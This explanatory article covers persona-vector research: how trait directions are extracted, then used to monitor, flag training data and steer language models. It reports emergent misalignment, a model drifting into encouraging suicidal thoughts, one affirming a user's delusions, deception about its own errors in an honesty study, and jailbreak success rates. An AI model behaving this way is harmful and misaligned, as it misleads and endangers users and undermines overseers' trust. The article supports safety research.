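# Persona vectors and preventative steering against harmful trait shifts in language models

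## What is a persona vector, and how is it found?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or flattery. Researchers find it by comparing the model's internal activity when its answers show the trait with its activity when they don't. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work led by participants in Anthropic's Fellows program. They used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the paper for general readers, they focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). They also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

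### Activations, fine-tuning and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and at each layer it computes a list of a few thousand numbers for that token, called an activation. Each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to that activation. The running total is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

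Activations change with every text. The weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes, stay fixed once training ends. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset for some particular purpose, and it changes the weights. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations: while the model runs, someone adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the residual stream. If h is the activation at some layer and v the vector, the rule is

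h ← h + c · v

where c is the steering coefficient. A positive c pushes the output toward whatever v stands for and a negative c pushes it away. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the scale for an "evil" vector. At a coefficient of 0.5 the advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it includes manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it is extreme. Lambert traces the underlying idea to Word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen".

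### The finding that prompted the work

In February 2025, a group that included Evans reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave harmful answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

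In their control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class. The code was identical in the second case, so its flaws cannot be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues proposed that the assistant's apparent intent matters. One natural interpretation is that the model can already write as a malicious character, and that fine-tuning on sabotaged code makes it more likely to do so.

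If so, the change should be visible as movement along some direction inside the model. Chen and her co-authors looked for such directions and built datasets to test them. One dataset consisted of wrong answers to math questions, and models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

### The extraction pipeline

The procedure starts with a trait's name and a short description. A strong language model uses these to write pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study then answers a set of questions under both kinds of prompt.

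Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pipeline for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Shifting the Gradient* and describe the prompts they used for "evil". The eliciting prompt begins "You are an evil assistant." and continues with one of five more specific instructions. The contrasting prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The choice of contrast matters because the vector measures the difference between the two sets of answers. Here it runs from ordinary helpfulness to malice, but it would start from a different point if the contrasting prompt demanded kindness. The usual set of responses is small, with 20 questions under five phrasings of the instruction making 100 responses.

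A model told to be evil does not always comply, so a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Grant and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if the answer to the eliciting prompt scored at least 50 and the answer to the neutral prompt scored below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also discarded incoherent answers. They treat this filtering as necessary for getting a meaningful direction, and at some early stages of training they could not build a vector because the model's text was incoherent or did not express the trait.

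For each surviving answer the researchers average the activations over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt. They do this separately at every layer. Then they average over all the answers that show the trait, average over all the contrasting answers, and subtract:

v = mean(trait) − mean(opposite)

This yields one vector per layer. They steer the model with each vector and keep the one that changes the trait most. The best layers tend to be in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Grant and colleagues used the 20th of 28 layers.

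Steering also tests whether a vector affects the trait it is named after. This test is needed because any two sets of text differ in their mean activations, and most such differences have nothing to do with character. Anthropic reported that adding the vector changed behavior as expected for all three main traits. For example, steering with the "evil" vector produced talk of unethical acts, and steering with the "hallucination" vector produced invented facts. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of vectors for personality traits, found that trait scores rose steadily as the positive steering coefficient increased, and that vectors for opposite traits pointed in strongly opposed directions.

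The pipeline needs only a description of a trait, so it scales easily to many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 traits, with 2,400 responses on each side of every trait, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53, with 40 questions per trait.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two answers that show the trait have average activations of (5, 1) and (3, 3), so their mean is (4, 2). Two contrasting answers have (0, −1) and (2, −3), with a mean of (1, −2). The persona vector is

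v = (4, 2) − (1, −2) = (3, 4)

and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

The projection of a new activation onto v measures how far the activation lies along v. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the length of v. For the activation (2, 4), it is (3 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 4.4. The mean of the trait answers projects to 4.0 and that of the contrasting answers to −1.0, so the new activation looks like those from the trait answers. The activation (4, −2) projects to only 0.8, although its first number is as large as that of the trait mean.

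Steering by adding half of v to the activation (1, 0) gives (2.5, 2) and raises the projection from 0.6 to 3.1. Real vectors and activations vary in length, so a coefficient of 2 can change activations slightly in one model and drastically in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express the coefficient as a fraction of the typical size of an activation at the layer where they add the vector.

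### Scoring a trait, and what the score misses

Nearly every result on persona vectors depends on a trait expression score. The model answers 20 open-ended questions meant to elicit the trait, ten times each, and a judge model rates the 200 answers from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait. The score is the average rating. Grant and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and calculated each rating by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each, rather than using the single number it printed.

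A model's average trait score doesn't show how much its answers vary. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned one model with preventative steering (adding the vector during fine-tuning), and its mean "evil" score was 33. However, 30% of its answers scored 50 or more, and its replies to a single question about conflict between groups ranged from 0 to 90. Scores also depend on the setting, and this model's mean dropped to about 5 when they replaced the system prompt used in training with a different one. A model so damaged that it emits strings of unrelated words scores 0 for evil, the same as a harmless one, so researchers have the judge rate coherence separately.

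Scores also depend on which judge is used. Grant and colleagues gave 3,200 answers to five judge configurations, and all five ranked the models in almost the same order. The absolute scores differed, with GPT-4.1-mini about ten points more lenient than the median, so scores from papers with different judges are not comparable. Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may agree partly by responding to the same style. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a separate group, showed in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that predictors using only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

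More reassuringly, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, cite a check in which the standard judge for emergent misalignment agreed with two human annotators 91% and 93% of the time. A fall from 90 to 5 on such a scale is surely real, though a gap of three or four points may not be.

### Reading the vector before the model answers

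Subtracting a persona vector while the model runs can suppress the trait, but the simplest use that requires no steering is monitoring. Chen and her co-authors wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, paired them with various questions and measured the projection onto the vector. High projections were associated with answers that showed the trait. As Lambert explains, the measurement comes at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but produced nothing. An operator could therefore, in principle, stop a bad answer before it starts.

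In a separate check, *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write five system prompts for each of five levels of every trait, and found that the projections rose linearly with the level. Both tests put the trait into the instructions, though, which is the easy case. A monitor would be more valuable for detecting drift that nobody asked for. Lambert describes one instance from research on the assistant axis, a related direction that separates a model's default character from the other roles it can play. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, the activations of Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the default character turn by turn, and the model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The measurement detected the drift, but a single conversation isn't enough to estimate how often it would miss drift or raise false alarms.

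### Flagging training data

The second use looks ahead to fine-tuning. Given a dataset, can one tell before training which traits it will instill? It is tempting to project the training responses onto the persona vector and pick out the high ones. But a response may score high merely because the prompt calls for it, and if the model would have answered in much the same way, training on it changes little. The authors therefore subtract the model's own answer. In the notation of Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, the projection difference of a training example is

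v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the prompt, y the response in the dataset, y′ the response that the model itself gives, and a(·) the activation. In the two-number example, take a training response at (3, 3). If the model's own answer lies at (1, −1), the difference is (2, 4), which projects to 4.4 after division by the length of v. If its own answer already lies at (3, 2), the result is only 0.8.

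This number, averaged over a whole dataset, was a good predictor of which traits each of the researchers' datasets would induce. The researchers then tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They fine-tuned separate models on the samples with the highest projection difference, the samples with the lowest, and a random set. The high samples raised the trait above the random baseline, and the low ones typically reduced it. The pattern held even after a language model had removed every sample that openly displayed the trait, so the vector detected something the filter had missed. For example, Anthropic reports that requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and that answers to vaguely specified questions promoted hallucination.

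Kowal and colleagues showed that the projection difference approximates an influence function, which estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted for slightly more. An influence function uses gradients, which give the direction in which training would push the weights, and a very large matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Kowal and colleagues started with an example's influence on the activation along v. They then replaced both the curvature matrix and the matrix that links the test input to the training input with the identity matrix, which gave them the projection difference. This approximation discards most of the information about how the weights will move, but it is faster. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not including the time needed to invert the curvature matrix.

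They also tested whether the shortcut ranks training examples correctly. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of half sound and half flawed data, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and trained again. Projection methods beat influence functions when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice and the "evil" trait. But projection methods became unreliable on wrong math answers, which are among the data where a warning would be most useful. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because telling a bad dataset from a good one is easier than ranking the examples inside a mixture.

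On real data, the simplest variant, which doesn't subtract the model's own answer, did best. Kowal and colleagues trained a base model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full set raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that lay lowest along the "evil" vector gave the same 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The difference of 1.5 points in evil score is small on a 100-point scale. It is more striking that 5% of the data was enough to match the full set's score for following instructions.

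Work by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, suggests why obvious harmfulness is a poor guide to what training will do. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on career advice that was wrong or unsafe throughout, and 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the most estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A standard harmfulness classifier captured only part of these differences in influence. The most influential examples also varied between models, which favors measures that, like the projection difference, use activations from the model to be trained.

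The success of the LMSYS test may not carry over to books or web pages. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to identify 23 features that cause misaligned answers when amplified. They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated each feature most. Fine-tuning on those documents strengthened the matching feature in 21 of the 23 cases, but human-written text of this kind did not produce coherent misalignment, even after they recast it as answers to questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material produced a rate of 10.4%, with far less incoherence. Movement along a harmful direction therefore does not guarantee harmful behavior, although the two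 seem to go together in chatbot replies, the kind of text the LMSYS test used.

Chen and her co-authors leave open why the prediction works. They take their vectors from activations on responses that already show a trait, without using any information about weights or training. They suspect that a persona is a hidden state that persists over many tokens, so a model that has just expressed it will probably continue to do so. This explains monitoring better than fine-tuning, where the change has to persist in conversations that contain none of the training text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text, and those vectors still steered the finished assistant. The directions therefore exist long before fine-tuning, so later training can strengthen them without having to create them.

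## Can subtracting a persona vector suppress a trait while the model runs?

Subtracting a persona vector usually weakens the trait. The difficulty is doing so without damaging the model's other abilities, especially in a model that fine-tuning has already made worse. The operation is

h′ = h − c · v

This is the steering rule given earlier, with the same symbols but the sign reversed, so a positive c now suppresses the trait.

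A model generates text one token at a time, with one forward pass (a run through its layers) per token. Steering subtracts the vector in every forward pass, usually at the single layer where the vector works best. Some researchers also steer the prompt tokens, while others steer only the generated tokens. Setting c to 0 restores the original model.

In the two-number example, v was (3, 4). Subtracting half of it moves the activation (2, 4) to (0.5, 2) and lowers its projection from 4.4 to 1.9. The same subtraction lowers the projection of (4, −2), which already showed little of the trait, from 0.8 to −1.7, below the contrasting answers' mean of −1.0. Much of the damage probably comes from shifting every token's activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the trait it shows.

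### Suppression and its cost

Chen and her co-authors took models that had picked up a trait in fine-tuning and subtracted that trait's persona vector. Anthropic reports that this reversed the changes in character. It also made the models less capable, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The side effects are harder to see in models that have little of the trait to remove. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three released models without further fine-tuning. The models' trait scores started between 4% and 34%, and steering pushed all of them below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except with the hallucination vector in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40% at the highest coefficient. Since the models had not learned the traits from bad data, the test shows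 that subtraction works on a mild tendency but provides little evidence about a strong one.

A larger coefficient is not always more effective, either. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used the extraction method of Chen and her co-authors to build vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, and added them at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, expression of the behavior rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, the steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when the researchers prompted a model to behave in the desired way. They tested adding vectors, not subtracting them, but there is no obvious reason why subtracting at the same strength would do less damage. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not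 predict which vectors would work well (the correlation was −0.05). In practice, then, one finds c by trying several values.

### Earlier steering for refusal and safety

Steering a model by adding or subtracting vectors predates persona vectors. In 2023, Alexander Turner and others introduced Activation Addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces how this method developed into Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages such differences over many examples of a behavior to get a more robust vector.

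Nina Rimsky and others presented this second method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Their vectors included one for sycophancy and one for refusal. When they subtracted the sycophancy vector, Llama 2 answered a question about healing crystals by stating that no scientific evidence supports them. When they added the refusal vector, it answered a question about its favorite planet by stating that an AI assistant has no personal preferences. In 2024 Andy Arditi, who later co-wrote the persona vectors paper, and others reported that a single direction largely determines whether a chat model refuses.

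Researchers soon found that this kind of control could also make a model's ordinary answers worse. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) built a harmlessness vector for Llama 2 from pairs of good and bad responses to improper requests, such as refusing to explain how to hotwire a car versus explaining it. They subtracted the mean activation of the bad responses from that of the good ones and added the result at layers 2 to 22. When the vector was strong enough to improve safety, the quality of ordinary answers fell, in some cases by a full point on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks graded by GPT-4. They considered a one-point loss roughly equivalent to halving pretraining compute. The decline did not surprise them, because steering produces activations that did not occur in training.

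As a remedy, they first trained the model to give the same output on harmless requests with or without a steering vector, and then steered it. The number of successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) fell by 44%, while the MT-Bench score fell by only 1.5%. They also proposed using a classifier to pick out suspicious requests, so that the operator could steer the model only on those.

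An average effect can also hide failures on individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on two models. For each question, they varied the coefficient and measured the change in the model's preference for the answer that showed the behavior. The effect differed widely between questions, and in several datasets the vector shifted the preference the wrong way on almost half of them. Part of this variation came from the answer labels. Some vectors worked better when the relevant answer was labeled "A" and others when it was labeled "B", although the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Persona vectors come from open-ended answers, so they should avoid this bias, but the trait score can still rise on some questions while the average falls.

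Persona vectors borrow their arithmetic (averaging, subtracting, multiplying and adding) from this work. Chen and her co-authors contributed automatic extraction, which replaces hand-built sets of contrasting examples with a short description of the trait. They also introduced the use of the vectors during training.

They also aimed to change a model's character, whereas steering toward refusal is meant to change how it responds to harmful requests. Character shows in answers to any request. For example, a model shouldn't refuse to give an opinion on a poem, but its answer can still be flattery. This limits how far the remedies from refusal steering apply. A classifier can switch steering on when a request looks suspicious, but a model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to innocent questions, which wouldn't trigger the classifier.

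### Steering models that fine-tuning has already misaligned

Two studies from 2026 tried steering on such models and got quite different results. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and a direction for honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The system prompt ends with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. They then used logistic regression, a simple classifier, to find the direction that best separated activations on honest answers from those on dishonest ones. This direction lay close to the difference of means, so adding it is much the same as subtracting a vector for dishonesty.

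They compared uniform steering with two methods that leave most tokens alone. Both methods use the classifier's boundary, m, as a threshold and act only on a token whose projection, p, falls below it. One moves the token to a fixed target typical of honest answers. The other reflects it across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − p) · v

Here v has length 1 and α sets the strength. With m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −3 moves to 3, while a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1. The correction is therefore larger for tokens that are further below m.

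All three methods restored much of the honesty that a malicious system prompt had suppressed, but uniform steering lowered scores on all three of Herbster and colleagues' capability tests, including MMLU. Reflection preserved capability best. Moving tokens to a fixed target did nearly as well, except when steering Llama toward honesty. In that case, the activations for neutral text lay near or below the boundary, so the method altered many tokens that needed no correction. The loss of capability that Chen and her co-authors saw may therefore come more from steering every token than from steering itself.

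Herbster and colleagues also tested steering on a misaligned model, a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It scored 46.2% on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy, compared with 56.3% for the original model. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection. The steering direction came from the original model and still worked after fine-tuning, which is useful because developers normally have a trusted earlier version. However, both scores are far above the original model's, so steering did more than reverse the drop in honesty, and it may not have undone the other effects of fine-tuning. MASK also doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful advice.

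Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, measured misalignment more broadly and got a less encouraging result. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that handles images as well as text, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures. A judge model scored three answers to each question for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the highest score. The average of these scores rose from 1.37 before fine-tuning to 70.71 after.

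To build their vector, they subtracted the original model's mean activation from that of the fine-tuned model on the same prompts. They then subtracted this vector in every forward pass, at either layer 20 or layer 25, with these results:

| Treatment of the misaligned model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.71 |
| Steering at layer 20, coefficient 1.1 | 55.34 |
| Steering at layer 20, coefficient 1.7 | 50.36 |
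| Steering at layer 25, coefficient 1.1 | 55.32 |
| Steering at layer 25, coefficient 1.7 | 69.09 |
| Further fine-tuning on harmless data | 40.79 |

At layer 25, stronger steering undid nearly all of the improvement, probably because the answers were losing coherence. Further fine-tuning worked better than any steering, although it used only about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain. Neither treatment brought the score close to the original 1.37.

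The vector in this experiment contains everything that fine-tuning changed on average, including style and subject, whereas a persona vector targets one trait and so might have fewer side effects. The result also suggests a limit that would apply to both kinds of vector. A coefficient of 1 moves the average activation on those prompts back to where it was before fine-tuning, yet a coefficient of 1.1 left a score of 55. The remaining misalignment probably comes from changes that a constant shift at one layer can't reverse, such as altered weights in later layers.

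The two studies may have reached different results because their models differ in size by a factor of more than 17, because one steered selectively and the other uniformly, or because they measured different things. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same misaligned model.

### When the vector no longer fits

Researchers normally extract a persona vector while the model is in its default role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differs depending on which persona the model is playing, and that these differences affect both steering and monitoring. A vector may therefore work worst when the model has left its usual character, which is when an operator would want to use it. The dependence is evidently not total, since the honesty direction of Herbster and colleagues survived fine-tuning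 on bad financial advice.

Traits with different names are also not fully separate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector built for sycophancy with existing vectors for roles, each of which is the difference between the model in a role and the model as its default assistant. Some role vectors reduced sycophancy about as well as the purpose-built one. If several directions lower the same trait, a vector that lowers it has not necessarily isolated it.

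The right coefficient depends on the setting too. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared models in single-turn chat with the same models working as agents, which use tools over several steps. The strength needed for half of the full effect shifted clearly in four models, downward in three and upward in one. A coefficient tuned in chat can therefore be too strong or too weak for an agent. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) also found one case where steering to reduce hallucination weakened a model's refusals.

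### The Assistant Axis

An operator could try to keep the model in its normal character instead of suppressing bad traits one at a time. Christina Lu and colleagues explored this in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each role much as one does for a trait. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. Evaluators and reviewers were among the most similar to it, bards and ghosts among the least, and the order was very similar in all three models. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean activation over all the roles.

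Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions on this axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding or writing kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position but hardly predicted how far it had moved since its previous answer, so a practical question can bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to the assistant's range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

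Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end and more common far from it, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But being far from that end did not always mean being harmful. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, and only the demon was especially likely to help with harmful requests.

The intervention that they tested is called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

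Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto it, and τ is a threshold. If the projection is at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. For example, if τ is 3 and the projection is 1, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the projection up to 3. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which is about the assistant's own average. They had to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

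Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of the attempts successful. The result may also be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests.

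Capping also helped in replays of individual conversations. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about a conscious AI that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen gave measured answers to the same user messages. In these cases, the model had slipped out of a good default character. If fine-tuning has corrupted the default itself, an axis measured on that model would point toward the corrupted character, so capping would need the axis and threshold from an earlier version. Lu and colleagues did not test this. They consider using capping in deployed products an open challenge, and suggest exploring preventative steering during training as an alternative.

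## Does adding the bad trait during fine-tuning stop the model from learning it?

Adding a trait's persona vector during fine-tuning usually reduces how much of the trait the model learns, and sometimes blocks it completely. Chen and her co-authors call this preventative steering. The finished model runs without the vector, so the method might avoid the damage inference-time steering does to a model's abilities. How well it works depends on the trait, the coefficient and the number of layers steered. A coefficient high enough to block the trait can also block things the developer wants the model to learn.

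### The procedure

Fine-tuning repeats one cycle many times. The model reads a batch of training conversations and predicts each next token, a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Preventative steering changes the activations from which the model makes those predictions:

1. Extract the persona vector v from the model before fine-tuning.
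2. In every forward pass of fine-tuning, add c · v to the residual stream.
3. Compute the loss from the steered predictions and update the weights, keeping v fixed.
4. Remove v when training ends.
5. Test the model without it.

In their version, Grant and colleagues added the vector at a single layer and at every token, including prompt tokens. They made three passes through 4,681 training examples, which took about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip.

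Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine because a dose of "evil" makes the model more resilient to evil training data. According to the researchers, the vector already supplies the personality change needed to fit the data, so training pushes the weights less toward that change.

The two-number example shows how this could work. Suppose that fitting the data means moving the average activation from (1, −2) to (4, 2), a shift of v = (3, 4). With c = 1, the vector provides the whole shift, and removing it returns the model to (1, −2). With c = 0.5, training shifts the weights to supply the other half, so the finished model ends at (2.5, 0). With c = 2, the vector overshoots, training compensates with a shift of −v, and the finished model ends at (−2, −6), with less of the trait than it had at the start. Real training is messier, and later measurements of the training gradient complicate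 this explanation, but experiments have found both partial protection and overshoot.

Some early readers objected to making a model malicious on purpose, even temporarily. They worried that a bug could leave the vector in place at deployment, or that a very capable model could do harm during training. Testing the finished model should catch such a bug. The risk of harm during training is small in this kind of fine-tuning, because the model only predicts existing text. It would be more serious in reinforcement learning, where a steered model would generate its own answers and might take actions.

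### The original tests

Chen and her co-authors built datasets that teach bad traits, and some of the datasets do so openly. One question in the "evil" data, which Grant and colleagues reused, asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives. The normal answer recommends active listening, the medium one recommends exploiting the person's emotional vulnerabilities, and the heavy one recommends gaslighting and isolating them.

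Training on other datasets, such as the wrong math answers, produces the traits through mistakes alone. These datasets are harder to guard against because a filter for malice or flattery would remove nothing.

Anthropic reported that preventative steering kept models well behaved when they were trained on data that would otherwise have taught them bad traits, with little or no loss on MMLU. Grant and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0 for evil before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the medium data raised the score to 34.3, while fine-tuning with a steering coefficient of 2 raised it to only 1.3. On the heavy data, the model scored 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. Raising the coefficient to 9 lowered the heavy-data score to 2.8.

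Low trait scores and a steady MMLU score are not enough to show that the method is useful, though. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that anything that prevents training, including a learning rate of zero, also prevents emergent misalignment. A learning rate of zero would also leave the MMLU score unchanged. A proper test needs data that also teach the model something worth learning.

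### Learning new facts

Two of the original authors, Chen and Arditi, published such a test in September 2025. They reasoned that, for a model, a true fact from after its training is much like an invented one, because it has learned neither. Training on new facts might therefore teach the model those facts, or it might teach it to state things it is unsure of, which would make it hallucinate more.

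Chen and Arditi had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts from after December 2023 and turn each into 20 question-and-answer conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the conversations and tried both preventative and inference-time steering at every layer with a range of coefficients. To test recall, they asked about each fact in wording that was not in the training data.

Before fine-tuning, the model answered about 6% of these questions correctly, since some later facts are easy to guess from earlier ones. Fine-tuning without steering raised this to 93%. Chen and Arditi compared the two kinds of steering at the coefficients that brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering, at a coefficient of 1.25, and 37% with inference-time steering, at a coefficient of 2.0. Preventative steering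 also preserved the model's MMLU score at every coefficient they tried, while inference-time steering lowered it substantially.

This is good evidence for preferring preventative steering, because it compares the methods on the same task and at the same level of hallucination. But it covers only one model and one trait. It also used plain subtraction as the inference-time method, and the selective methods that Herbster and colleagues tested might have kept more of the facts.

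### What steering blocks besides the trait

The 14 points of accuracy lost with preventative steering suggest that it also blocks some of the learning that the developer wants. Grant and colleagues measured this cost at several strengths, using a harmless habit. They put every answer in the heavy "evil" data into capital letters, so that the data taught malice and capitals together. Then they measured the evil score and the share of letters that each fine-tuned model capitalized:

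| Coefficient | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

With a coefficient of 1, the model learned to write in capital letters almost perfectly, but it also learned about two-thirds of the malice. With a coefficient of 3, it learned little of either. No setting stopped the model from learning the malice while still letting it learn the capitals, although an "evil" vector has no obvious connection to capital letters. MMLU would not detect this failure to learn, because it tests what the model already knew.

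The results also varied by trait. At a coefficient of 2, steering completely blocked three stylistic habits (talking like a pirate, answering in Spanish and writing in capitals), which reached scores of 79 to 98 without steering. Sycophancy fell only from 94.2 to 37.1, and hallucination fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 even at a coefficient of 9. Results also varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 55.8 for evil when Grant and colleagues steered it with a coefficient of 6.

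### Why coefficients are hard to compare

Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level with a steering coefficient of 1.25, while Grant and colleagues could not do so with 9. The data may explain part of the difference, since one dataset consisted of new facts and the other of answers that openly made things up. Chen and Arditi also steered every layer, while Grant and colleagues steered only one, so the coefficients are not directly comparable.

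Because additions to the residual stream carry forward, a persona vector measured at a late layer already includes differences that arose earlier. Suppose a model has three layers, and the difference between trait and contrasting answers, reduced to a single number, is 1 after the first layer, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Steering only the third layer with c = 1 adds 3. Steering each layer with its own vector adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 by the end, twice the measured difference. Adding only the increase at each layer (1, 1 and 1) would bring the total to 3. Even this calculation leaves out how the altered activations change what later layers add.

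Grant and colleagues warn of this compounding in their one experiment with all 28 layers. The vectors in that experiment measured how far malicious instructions shift the activations at each layer. With a coefficient of 1, they held the evil score to 13.0, while the ordinary persona vector at one layer, with the same coefficient, left it at 63.3. Because the vectors differed as well as the number of layers, compounding may not explain the whole gap.

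The best vector for a layer may depend on whether other layers are also steered. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trained vectors to reproduce the effect of a prompt. A vector trained for a single layer had to produce the whole effect alone, while vectors trained jointly for all layers could share it. At the same layer, the two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles. Persona vectors are calculated as differences between mean activations rather than trained, so this finding may not fully apply to them.

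It is fairer to compare the side effects of two methods at coefficients that give the same trait score, as Chen and Arditi did with the new facts.

### Harmless data and the dispute over MMLU

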